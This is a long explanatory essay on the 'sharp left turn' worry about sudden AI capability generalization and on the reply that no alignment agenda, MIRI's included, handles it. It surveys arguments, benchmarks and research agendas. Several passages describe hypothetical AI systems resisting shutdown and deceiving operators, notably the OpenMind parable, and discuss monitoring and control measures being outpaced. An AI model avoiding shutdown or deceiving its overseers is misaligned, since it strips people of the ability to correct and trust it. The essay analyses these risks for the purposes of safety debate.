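# The reply that no alignment agenda, MIRI's included, handles sudden capability generalization

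## What is sudden capability generalization, and why is it raised against developers' alignment plans?

Sudden capability generalization is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly becomes more capable across many fields at once, including fields far from anything in its training. Informed people disagree about whether this will happen, but critics of the leading AI companies, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the companies' plans for keeping AI under control would fail if it did. A common answer is that nobody, including MIRI, has a plan that would survive it, so the criticism gives the companies nothing to act on.

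Capability is what an AI system can do, and alignment is the property of reliably pursuing what its developers intend. Either one generalizes if it carries over from the setting where it was learned to settings that training did not cover. Suppose a trainee works the till of a small shop with the manager standing behind her. Over some months she learns to add up, read customers and keep a tidy ledger, and she never takes money. Then the manager goes abroad and leaves her the keys, the bank login and the suppliers' phone numbers. Her skills carry over with little trouble, because sums work the same way in a bank account as in a till. Whether her good conduct carries over depends on whether she was honest all along or behaved only because she was watched, and her months of correct behavior at the till fit both explanations equally well.

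MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for most of its history did theoretical research on how to align powerful AI. In 2023 it shifted its focus to policy. It criticizes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the worry its best-known form in a June 2022 post titled *A central AI alignment problem*, where he called the event the "sharp left turn". The topic page *Sharp Left Turn* on the forum LessWrong uses the phrase for an outcome in which abilities generalize across many domains but the alignment that held at earlier stages does not. The argument is mostly about why a sudden gain in ability should lead to that failure of alignment.

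Soares predicts that at some point a team will train an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough from its training, to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Its developers need not have trained it for its most impressive feats, just as natural selection did not select humans for rocketry. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He doesn't assume recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself to be smarter, and points out that humans outstrip every other animal without it.

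Many abilities would arrive together because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. Soares compares this to a well that a system slides into once training pushes it far enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that when an AI holds a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief or the faulty habit of thought behind it.

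Goals get no such correction. An AI with excellent judgment about the world can use it to pursue nearly any goal, so Soares treats the goal as a free parameter. Training rewards behavior that looks right in the cases developers check, but many different goals produce that behavior, and nothing in the world penalizes the system for having one that departs from the developers' intentions in other cases.

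Soares also expects the jump to undo safety training, not just outpace it. Suppose developers have trained a model to accept shutdown. A system that reasons well will find that shutdown interferes with almost any goal, so this training now conflicts with everything else the system has learned. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems that, as a special exception, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems, but he thinks it will very likely break on new ones.

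Both men rely on one historical case. Over a very long time, natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and its relatives'. Humans evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a desire for genetic fitness itself, and in the ancestral environment those drives led to much the same behavior. Then human abilities grew rapidly, and people came to understand genetic fitness well enough to pursue it on purpose, but they invented condoms instead. Yudkowsky adds that, on his rough chronology, human behavior diverged from genetic fitness during a late burst of technology that upset many of the old assumptions at about the same time, rather than with farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year run. Anyone checking on humans at intervals would have seen little wrong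 until nearly the end.

Soares illustrates this with a parable about a fictional company, OpenMind. The company trains its AI in video games to follow an objective written in English, to let designated characters remove it from play, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains the AI to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the techniques that made the AI's thinking more accurate keep working, but the ones that made it accept shutdown no longer do, so it starts avoiding shutdown and deceives its operators when that helps.

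Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone will get alignment right the first time, but they think the problem is solvable. Soares regards it as a normal scientific problem, of the sort humanity has mastered before, and says he is pessimistic because so few people work on its central part. Yudkowsky thinks a hundred years and unlimited retries would be enough. Neither asks for a proof of safety, and Soares would call an artificial general intelligence "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

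Critics describe the frontier developers' plans as testing each model, repairing its faults, and applying the lessons to the next one. This works only if AI abilities grow gradually enough for people to test and correct safety methods along the way, an assumption called the continuity premise. If abilities jumped suddenly instead, faults that never appeared in weaker models would appear together in a system already able to do irreversible damage, and the developers' earlier tests would have covered a different kind of system. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. In a follow-up post, Soares argued that the research proposals of the time neglected the problem.

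### The case that alignment carries further

The argument has drawn serious objections, some from people who share the general worry. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, reviews both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He ends up mostly pessimistic but rejects the argument's most famous piece of evidence.

According to Byrnes's summary, Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope hold that alignment should generalize *further* than capability, because people usually find it much easier to know what they want than how to get it. Somebody with no idea how to make a super-plague is still firmly against making one. So if training can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences already cover things that nobody can yet do, and when the AI is unsure it can ask a person or act conservatively. A commenter under the review added that developers give their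 models far more to learn from than natural selection gave humans, including court judgments, thousands of philosophy books, and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions attached.

Byrnes's answer in effect returns to the trainee and her manager. The optimists are right if the AI has a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient, but they have not shown that a motivation that looks robust now will survive repeated large changes in what the system knows and can do.

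Byrnes does agree with Pope, though, that natural selection is a poor analogy for training a model. He instead compares the human genome to the code a developer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Evolution is then something like an automated search over a handful of settings. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose essays he also covers, dispute even the claim that humans have failed by the standard of natural selection. They argue that humans have not gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may yet spread much further.

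Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who built humans 100,000 years ago with genetic fitness in mind, tested them in the Africa of the time, then left and came back in 2025. She finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring video-game worlds from the sofa. Developers can do better than Ev, in particular by supervising their systems while they run. Byrnes grants that this makes a big difference but doubts that the advantage will last.

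Byrnes's reason is that he takes the sharp left turn to be the shift to AI that can expand knowledge by itself in any field, as humans do. People generate ideas, select the good ones and build on those, again and again. That loop took them from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains and no outside engineer upgrading them. The models of early 2025, he argued, improved only because humans kept supplying new data and training methods. He expects people to build AI that runs the whole loop by itself because an assistant that needs a human at every step is worth much less. Pope sees no reason to expect a break like the one between humans and other apes. He says humans pulled ahead by passing ideas to one another at high bandwidth, which language models already do. Byrnes thinks this accounts for generating ideas but not for selecting them or building on them.

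The commenter who praised the richness of training data also stated the continuity premise, that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes replied that the absence of a turn so far is not evidence about kinds of systems that don't exist yet. But he also wrote that he would bet on a transition longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

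This concession is bigger than it looks, because Soares's charge needs both a failure of alignment and a gain in capability too fast for anyone to respond to. Byrnes keeps the first and gives up part of the second. Two years would give developers time for a good deal of testing, and his complaint becomes that they will probably waste it. Evolution still provides only one contested case in which a crude process produced general intelligence whose aims did not match the criterion that shaped it. That case shows such a mismatch can happen, but not how likely it is when developers can see the danger coming, and Soares himself allows that such people have a better chance than natural selection did.

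### Progress to late 2026

Measured AI progress partly supports both sides. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). In a longer series from Epoch AI, the pace nearly doubled once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, but the scores did not jump suddenly.

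Scores on single tests can look quite different. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every frontier system tested at the launch scored below 1%, and the highest was Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. Some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* follow, beside those on the older puzzle test ARC-AGI-2.

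| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, each from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can carry forward between moves. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. Because the Standard harness is the same for every company, 62.7% is the fair score to compare with earlier models. It is still a rise from about 8% in eight weeks, during which the best ARC-AGI-2 score barely moved. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function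 change" but, in the same analysis, declined to call it artificial general intelligence, noting that the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

Part of the sudden jump in scores may come from how the test works. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human, so a steady gain in understanding could appear as a sudden gain in score. However, the same model gained about 37 points from a harness that changed how it kept track of its work, which suggests that a developer could unlock a large ability in an existing system without training a new one.

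Another jump came in November, in robotics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The improvement extended to tasks the company had never explicitly trained the model on. The same upgrade brought a more ordinary rise on a coding test, from 56.3% to 69.9%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among several advances.

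In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. Faster research shortens the time between model generations, leaving less time for testing even if no single step is large. Mowshowitz found the new model's results on biological risk only modestly better than its predecessor's and doubted that this way of testing would catch a real step change in advance.

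Neither the steady line nor the jumps settle the dispute. An index built from many tests will look smooth if the jumps on individual tests come at different times, and a jump on one test can be too narrow to matter. More importantly, both measure ability, while the sharp left turn is a claim about what happens to goals. Anthropic says the new models did as well as or better than its recent ones on most alignment measures. Optimists would predict this, but Soares also wrote in 2022 that AIs would improve on such measures before the turn, creating a false sense of security.

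Soares acknowledged that, on his model, people who doubt it will probably go on doubting until it is too late, because everyone has already seen most of the advance evidence he expects. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI passing certain thresholds of ability without its capabilities suddenly generalizing. He could not specify the thresholds, but hoped to know them when he saw them. Skeptics can fairly hold that against him, since a forecast that rules out so little gains little support from not being contradicted. The continuity premise has a similar weakness, because smooth progress before a jump looks the same as smooth progress with no jump coming.

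Byrnes's version gives an observer more to look for, because it describes an AI that keeps building on its own discoveries in a field with no external check on its answers. Fable 5.2 may be a step in that direction. By Anthropic's account, the model started from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. But an engineer set the task, and booting the system is an external check on the result. ARC-AGI-3 and RoboDojo also have external checks, in the form of built-in scores.

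## What exactly is the reply that the critics have no working plan either?

The reply concedes more than it first seems to. Someone who makes it can accept that a sudden jump is possible, and even that the developers' methods would not survive one. The complaint is that a developer who took the criticism to heart would find nothing better to do. In steps, it goes like this:

1. If an AI's abilities suddenly generalized far beyond its training, the frontier developers' alignment plans would fail.
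2. Every other available alignment agenda (a research program meant to produce a method for aligning powerful AI) would fail too, MIRI's included.
3. A criticism gives a developer reason to change course only if some available alternative would do better in the case that the criticism describes.
4. So the criticism gives developers no reason to change course.

Premise 1 is the critics' charge, so the charge stands even if every step of the argument is right. The conclusion is only that the charge should not affect what developers do.

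Premise 2 is stronger than what the critics claim. Even in the July 2022 post where he called the problem neglected, Soares mentioned some research proposals he found promising. A promising proposal isn't yet a method that works, so the premise may still be true of everything a developer could use today, but new research could make it false.

The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises. Premise 2 covers only alignment agendas, while premise 3 covers alternatives of any kind, which include a developer delaying its next training run or supporting an international halt. The argument needs a further premise that those options would do no better.

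### Three versions

People who say "MIRI has no plan either" can mean quite different things by it. Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam would burst in a very large flood, and the mayor wants to brush her off. He could say any of the following:

- **(a) You failed too.** The engineer used to design dams herself and none of hers would have held, so her warning doesn't count.
- **(b) Nothing else does better.** No dam that anyone can build would hold in such a flood, so the town has nothing to switch to.
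- **(c) The test is a bad one.** If no dam can pass it, a very large flood is the wrong standard for judging dams.

The mayor needs different evidence for each answer. For (a) he needs only the engineer's record. For (b) he needs to know about all the town's options, including ones that aren't dams, such as moving the houses uphill. For (c) he has to show that no dam *could* pass, which is much harder than showing that none does yet. With AI, a single agenda that handled a sudden jump in capability would refute (b) and (c), but it would refute (a) only if it was MIRI's.

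### Who has made the reply

The best-known occasion is a December 2022 forum thread, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, in which Rob Bensinger wrote up a point on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares, his colleagues at MIRI. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment, which the three described as a variant of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for writing it down, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They argued that writing a plan forces an organization to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and see what has to change in light of new information. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan. Soares guessed that individual staff had plans, or pieces of plans, which the organizations had not agreed on.

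A commenter then asked, "What's MIRI's current plan?" The commenter knew that MIRI had moved away from an earlier program but couldn't remember the current plan, and the question doesn't read as hostile. A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI had no organizational plan for solving alignment at the time, and that a plan is crucial for organizations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MIRI was not doing.

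Other commenters argued about whether the difference mattered. One objected that MIRI did want to build a "friendly" (safe and beneficial) AI, so what it would do if it thought it could build one seemed relevant. Another thought it made sense for a very small group that wasn't building anything to lack a plan in that sense, and added that MIRI had written far more about how one might do it than the institutions building AGI.

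So in the thread, MIRI's own staff stated the part of premise 2 that concerns MIRI. Neither the person who asked the question nor a commenter who called OpenAI's approach "our approach" said that OpenAI could therefore ignore the criticism. The commenter thanked people for their critiques, asked for more, and pointed to a longer post on why the approach gave grounds for optimism.

The same thread contains a counterexample to premise 3. One reader spent about two hours listing the assumptions behind OpenAI's plan. One assumption was that there would be no "lethal discontinuities", meaning that OpenAI would either hold back each new model until the alignment work on the previous one was ready, or could count on the previous one to do no fatal damage in the meantime. The reader wanted OpenAI to state such assumptions openly, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure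 for changing course if they failed. OpenAI could have done all of that without being offered a better alignment agenda.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, put forward the broadest form of premise 2. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and he went through the alignment researchers camp by camp. He was very skeptical that MIRI's abstract work on subjects like decision theory would get anywhere. He thought the closest thing to a real plan was the one the companies favored, which was to train models on human feedback for as long as that works, then use smarter AIs to help people supervise, and finally use minimally aligned AIs to help with alignment research. But he thought this plan felt too much like improvising, and he wasn't confident that events would move slowly enough for it.

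Aschenbrenner was writing about the whole problem of supervising systems smarter than people, and a sudden jump in capability is only the harshest case of it. His conclusion was also the opposite of the reply's. He thought developers should change what they were doing because nobody was handling the problem adequately, and he wanted an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for covid vaccines.

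*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post about MIRI's 2024 strategy, comes closer to version (b). It says the strategy seems absurd on the surface, since MIRI puts the chance of doom at around 99%, wants to stop AGI research entirely, and knows that this probably won't work. The complaint is about MIRI's remedy, not its research record. The post also says that the strategy became easier to understand after its author spent some time on MIRI's arguments about AI risk.

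Developers' staff say something different in public. An Anthropic researcher adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document written for colleagues inside the company. The title concedes much of premise 2, and the author thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but neither point is an argument that critics should produce a plan or be quiet. OpenAI has relied instead on the continuity premise. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) objects that OpenAI seems to use "continuous" to mean slow and gradual while also expecting centuries of change to fit into a few years. A curve without breaks can still be very steep, and predicting a chaotic period doesn't make it safe. This dispute is about whether and how the dangerous case will arise, whereas the reply takes that case as given.

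Staff of frontier developers are not known to have made the whole argument publicly. The reply appears mostly in forum debates, often as a question or an aside, and the numbered version above is partly a reconstruction that combines points from several people. Developers shouldn't be held to it as their official position.

### Why "you failed too" does not answer the charge

Philosophers call version (a) a *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as refusing to accept a view or recommendation because the person offering it doesn't follow it. Its example is a neighbor who advises regular exercise but never exercises. The encyclopedia treats this as a kind of *ad hominem* argument, which uses the speaker's faults or situation against the speaker's claims. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* notes that textbooks also apply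 the term to answering criticism of one's behavior by pointing out that the critic has behaved the same way.

Suppose a doctor who smokes tells a patient that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The patient would be right to call her a hypocrite, but that wouldn't change his risk of lung cancer. Similarly, whether OpenAI's methods would fail after a sudden jump in capabilities depends on the methods and the jump, and would be unaffected if MIRI closed tomorrow.

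MIRI is in a better position than the doctor because it isn't much of a hypocrite. According to the philosopher Scott Aikin, in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008), a charge of hypocrisy is fair only if the critic acts against the advice regularly, at about the time of giving it, and in similar circumstances. A father who sends his small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up himself has no double standard, because adults need less sleep. An atheist who was once an altar boy has just changed his mind. MIRI doesn't train frontier models, and its turn to policy is what one might expect of people who had tried the research and come to doubt that it would be ready in time.

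A critic's own failure can lend some weight to their warning. Aikin calls this "tu quoque judo" because the critic uses the force of the accusation against the accuser. For example, a father who smokes warns his son not to start because smoking is addictive, and the son objects that his father smokes. If the father thinks he should quit but can't, his smoking supports his warning. Similarly, if MIRI worked on alignment for years and found no method, this is some evidence for its claim that alignment is hard.

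The lack of a working plan is evidence that alignment is hard, but how strong depends on the quality of the attempts to find one. Aschenbrenner argued that the whole field's effort had been too small to build GPT-4, let alone AGI, so its lack of success is almost no evidence about whether alignment can be solved. If he was right, the lack of a plan does little to support MIRI's case. It doesn't help the developers either, because the main reason for it would then be that too little work had been done, and they are among the few organizations with the money and staff to do more.

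### What a critic's record can show

Aikin accepts that the textbook form of the argument is a fallacy, but thinks a charge of hypocrisy can bear indirectly on the issue in several ways. For example, if people's regular conduct shows that they don't believe what they say, others have less reason to take their word for it. The charge would damage MIRI's credibility if it were training frontier models while predicting that they would kill everyone, but MIRI doesn't train them.

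Competence is a more serious matter for MIRI. A poor record in a field is a reason to defer less to someone's judgment in it, and MIRI's failure to produce an alignment method counts against its judgment of which research is worth pursuing. It counts much less against MIRI's ability to find faults in other people's plans, since finding a flaw takes less skill than devising a plan that works. Aikin adds that a critic's own conduct doesn't matter if nobody can fault the argument. But many listeners can't check the argument themselves, and they may reasonably suspect that an incompetent or insincere speaker has cherry-picked the evidence or left out the standard objections.

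How much MIRI's record matters therefore depends on the audience. An alignment researcher can work through Soares's argument and has little need to ask about the record, but a government minister has more, particularly because part of the case rests on Soares's judgment. For example, he hoped to recognize certain thresholds when he saw them. Anyone asked to rely on that judgment can fairly ask how well MIRI has judged such things before.

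A critic's conduct can also be evidence about whether a proposal is workable. If people who have the means and the motive to follow their own advice don't follow it, the advice may be too hard to follow. If MIRI were urging developers to take up its old research program, its own departure from that program would be a good reason to decline. But MIRI proposes an international halt, which a nonprofit can't carry out by itself. Aikin compares this sort of case to a train robbery. The passengers could overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but one who rushed him alone would be shot, so a passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays in his seat is no hypocrite. The difficulty of getting everybody to act together is still a fair objection to the proposal, but the proposer's conduct is not evidence of that difficulty.

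The last legitimate use of the reply is to expose a double standard. MIRI could fairly ask Anthropic and DeepMind for a plan when it had none itself, because the two companies were building the dangerous technology and MIRI wasn't. A building inspector can likewise ask for a builder's drawings without having any of his own. But MIRI now recommends something, and developers may hold that recommendation to the standard MIRI set in 2022 by asking what it assumes, how it might fail, and what would show that it had failed. The philosopher Christoph Lumer, commenting on later work by Aikin and two colleagues, summarized the traditional view that a *tu quoque* is a legitimate request for someone to make their positions coherent, but not a good argument.

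Developers could easily answer their critics with "if you were in our place, you'd do the same." Perhaps anyone from MIRI running a company with rivals close behind would also press ahead. *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011) covers this form of the complaint. It gives the example of a general on trial for firebombing civilians who says that the other side's army would have done it too. She may be right about the other army, but that is no defense, because people under pressure would often do things they don't endorse.

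The three philosophers propose asking whether being in the other person's place would improve the critic's judgment or distort it. A politician who pictured himself as a poor teenager might judge harsh school punishments better than he does now. But fans see a match less accurately than neutrals do, and the paper cites a 1954 study of a Dartmouth-Princeton football game in which each side's supporters saw the same game in their own team's favor. Running a frontier company probably both improves and distorts judgment, since it brings close knowledge of the systems and a large financial stake in believing they are safe. So guessing that MIRI's staff would behave the same way does little to show whether they would be right to.

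Version (a) can therefore lower a listener's trust in MIRI's unsupported opinions, but it can't show that the developers' plans would work, or that developers may ignore an argument they can check. It also tends to waste time. Aikin points out that people often turn to a speaker's character when they are losing the argument about the subject, and that this makes others suffer socially for having views. An article in Scientific American's sister magazine *Mind* advised readers to suppress their instinctive reaction to accusations of duplicity so they could focus on the real issue.

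### Advocates of a slowdown ask the same question

People who don't defend the developers also demand an alternative. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Introducing Plan A*, about a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting team at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to develop AI under joint limits. Alexander begins by complaining that nobody has a plan for what to do if powerful AI turns out to be real. He says politicians offer only slightly more or less regulation, or a promise to react as things come up.

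Alexander says Kokotajlo's team intends the scenario as a "floor". When a politician proposes a job retraining program or a ban on data centers, people should ask whether the proposal includes a vision of where everything ends up, and whether that vision is as good as Plan A. Anyone who opposes the plan should think hard about what the government will do instead once a crisis becomes obvious, and whether they would like the result better.

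This is roughly premise 3, and it comes from somebody who wants AI development to go more slowly. Alexander asks his opponents to compare outcomes, as version (b) does, rather than telling them to keep quiet because they have failed. Asking for this comparison is reasonable when a politician is proposing a rival policy, but less reasonable as a condition on pointing out a mistake. For example, the forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. An expert who showed that the true figure was 60% would give them an excellent reason to revise the plan, even if she had no plan of her own.

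Advocates of a slowdown who ask politicians this question can hardly object when developers ask MIRI the same thing. But the comparison also has to include the developers' present course, and under premise 1 that course fails if the jump comes.

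## Does any existing alignment agenda address sudden generalization?

A few researchers have worked on something like a sudden capability jump, but none has produced a method that developers could use today. The frontier developers' own plans mostly depend on the jump not happening. Premise 2 is therefore about right as a claim about the available tools, but much weaker as a claim about the research.

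In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares applied roughly the same test to more than a dozen proposals. He asked whether researchers who achieved everything they hoped for would then know how to keep a system pursuing a goal of their choosing after its abilities had jumped. He treated their chance of achieving it as a separate matter. He compared the field to a pandemic preparedness program that ignores the worst outbreaks and gets people to eat better so that their immune systems will cope. Even if the diet campaign succeeded completely, the outbreak would still kill people. A vaccine project would at least address the actual problem, though it might well fail.

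Most of the post consists of short dialogues in which Soares wrote both parts, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals. Several of the researchers answered him in the comments, and a few of their answers change the assessment of their proposals.

### Proposals that leave the jump out

Owen Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors had proposed building AI systems that reliably tell the truth. Developers could ask such a system whether it was plotting against them, and fix the problem early. Soares objects that truthfulness is one more property that has to survive the jump in capabilities. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond, because diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas truth depends on what the listener understands and what a speaker may honestly leave out. Yet nobody knows how to build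 even the diamond maker so that it keeps making diamonds after its abilities jump. Offering truthful AI as the answer therefore assumes that somebody already knows how to make a property survive the jump.

Cotton-Barratt replied that he and his coauthors had never meant to solve the hard part. He thought truthful AI could leave society better placed to deal with it, and could draw talented people towards neighboring problems. He also said he couldn't see the hard part clearly, and worried that working on it too early would produce research that missed the point.

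Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. A powerful model may know things that it doesn't report, so the ELK researchers want to train a second component, a reporter, to truthfully answer questions about what the model knows. In Soares's version of the plan, the reporter reveals when the model starts to contemplate deception, and further training removes the tendency before it grows.

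Soares saw two problems. First, developers would correct bad behavior the same way they train models, by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves its results. But a jump in capability might come from somewhere else, just as most human technology accumulated in culture rather than in genes, and further training might then not correct the fault quickly enough. Second, the reporter might no longer be able to read the model's concepts. A scientist who had scanned our ancestors' brains through the ages might have learned to decode the visual cortex very well, but would then have been unable to decode what people were thinking when they took up abstract mathematics.

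The reporter could perhaps keep up, but only if it could make sense of an alien mind, which probably requires having gone through a capability jump itself. The developers would then have to keep the reporter honest too.

One of the ELK researchers answered that the project was about how to give a system the right training signal and wasn't meant to solve this problem. Soares was worried about whether the system comes to care about what the signal rewards. Christiano disagreed with Soares much more sharply, over the test itself.

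Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, had offered Soares an argument that no special method is needed. If developers can judge the consequences of an AI's actions well, every correction in training teaches the system a little about both how to achieve goals and which goals to pursue, so ability and alignment should grow together. Soares replied that this holds only for abilities that come from the training, and that a system that learns by itself, as people learn from textbooks, gets no such correction.

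Eric Drexler's AI services are an attempt to avoid the problem by dividing the work among many narrow systems, none of which has goals of its own about the future. Soares expected that either such systems would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem back. Even if Drexler's design worked, somebody else could build a general system whose capabilities jumped before the narrow ones had made the world safe. One commenter complained that MIRI's circle had caricatured Drexler's ideas for years, so Soares's verdict here may be among his less reliable ones. Soares was glad that somebody was trying to avoid the problem, but he didn't count the proposal as an attempt to solve it.

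### Proposals that attack it

Soares wholeheartedly endorsed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He thought it would solve the hard part only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the jump, the system was of a kind that people can aim at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do the aiming. He doubted all three. He also thought that most interpretability researchers had set themselves much easier targets, and that their progress was consistent with never reaching the ambitious ones. But he said he would count a serious attempt at the ambitious version as a real effort on the central problem.

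Soares was most encouraging about John Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that very different minds will arrive at similar ones, in a common format that mathematics can describe. Someone who understood that format could find a given concept inside an alien mind, even after the mind had changed a great deal. To align an AI, its developer would still have to make it pursue the concept. Soares said the work would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded and its main hypothesis was right, but he didn't believe the hypothesis.

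Soares also thought that Wentworth had mostly moved on to describing human values, and that nobody was spending much time on the promising part. Wentworth corrected him, saying he was spending most of his time on how abstractions end up represented in thinking systems, and wanted theorems showing that his results extend to new kinds of systems. He described this as a much more ambitious version of interpretability, which is roughly what Soares was asking for.

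In a footnote, Soares counted about four approaches that attacked some part of the problem (three with MIRI's support, plus natural abstractions), or five if sufficiently ambitious interpretability is included. He thought two more might make things slightly safer if somebody else solved the central difficulty, and that at least nine either assumed the difficulty away or hoped to avoid it. He added that most researchers were working on the less relevant approaches.

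A commenter offered another candidate, an agent they had designed with an adjustable setting. They could prove that, with the setting high enough, the agent would not try to kill everyone, although it would eventually at least match human intelligence. As Soares's test requires, the proof doesn't depend on the agent staying weak. However, it assumes that the true description of the world is among the agent's starting hypotheses, and nobody can run the agent in practice. The commenter considered these ordinary computer science problems and was baffled that almost nobody in the community discussed the work.

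None of this gives a developer a method for its next model, so anyone who makes the reply can still say that nothing works yet. But that could be true whether there have been few serious attempts or many. Soares said that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas, each of which he expected to fail, he would start to think the odds were good. If each of *n* independent agendas has a probability *p* of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, five agendas give about a 5% chance and a hundred give about 63%. These figures are only an illustration, and real agendas share assumptions and can fail together. Still, a developer who finds the present agendas hopeless has a reason to fund more of them.

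### What Google DeepMind's plan relies on

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. One of the assumptions they list, approximate continuity, is that general AI abilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually.

This assumption does not limit how fast AI can progress. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so accelerate AI progress enormously. Their assumption could still hold if ten years of progress happened in one, provided that each small increase in inputs brought a small increase in ability and the developer tested its methods at every step. They acknowledge that the developer would then have very little time to notice problems and react, and they suggest that AI might have to take over more of the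 safety work.

If a single step led from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, they think it "very likely" that they would have failed to foresee some major problem. This is close to premise 1, and it comes from the company whose plan is in question. They say their approach doesn't have to be robust to arbitrarily capable systems because they rely on continuity. They plan for the next several increases in scale and defer anything beyond that. The most capable system they consider would match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, along with goal drift, where a system's goals change over time. Goal drift is very close to Soares's central worry.

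The plan has some protection against unpredictable gains, because safety margins should widen as progress becomes less predictable. A margin means acting while a model is still well short of the dangerous level, which helps with a jump smaller than the margin. But a developer can't choose a margin for a jump of unknown size, except by stopping far short of the dangerous level.

Shah and colleagues also propose a second line of defense that doesn't require the model to be aligned. They would treat the AI as an untrusted employee, limit what it can access, and have other systems monitor it. This could still prevent harm if alignment failed to carry over when capabilities jumped, so it answers part of Soares's argument. They note that a system becomes harder to supervise as it pulls further ahead of its supervisor, so they want to use AI as the supervisor. But if one system suddenly leaps ahead,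 its monitor may still be at the old level.

By Soares's test, the plan doesn't address the jump, and it doesn't claim to. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, had already explained his thinking in 2022, when Soares used him as the model for one of the speakers in the dialogues. He agreed that the plans he considered didn't engage much with a sharp left turn. He thought one was unlikely and wanted to solve alignment in the worlds he expected. He added that he was *not* arguing that everyone is doomed if one happens and that people should therefore ignore the possibility.

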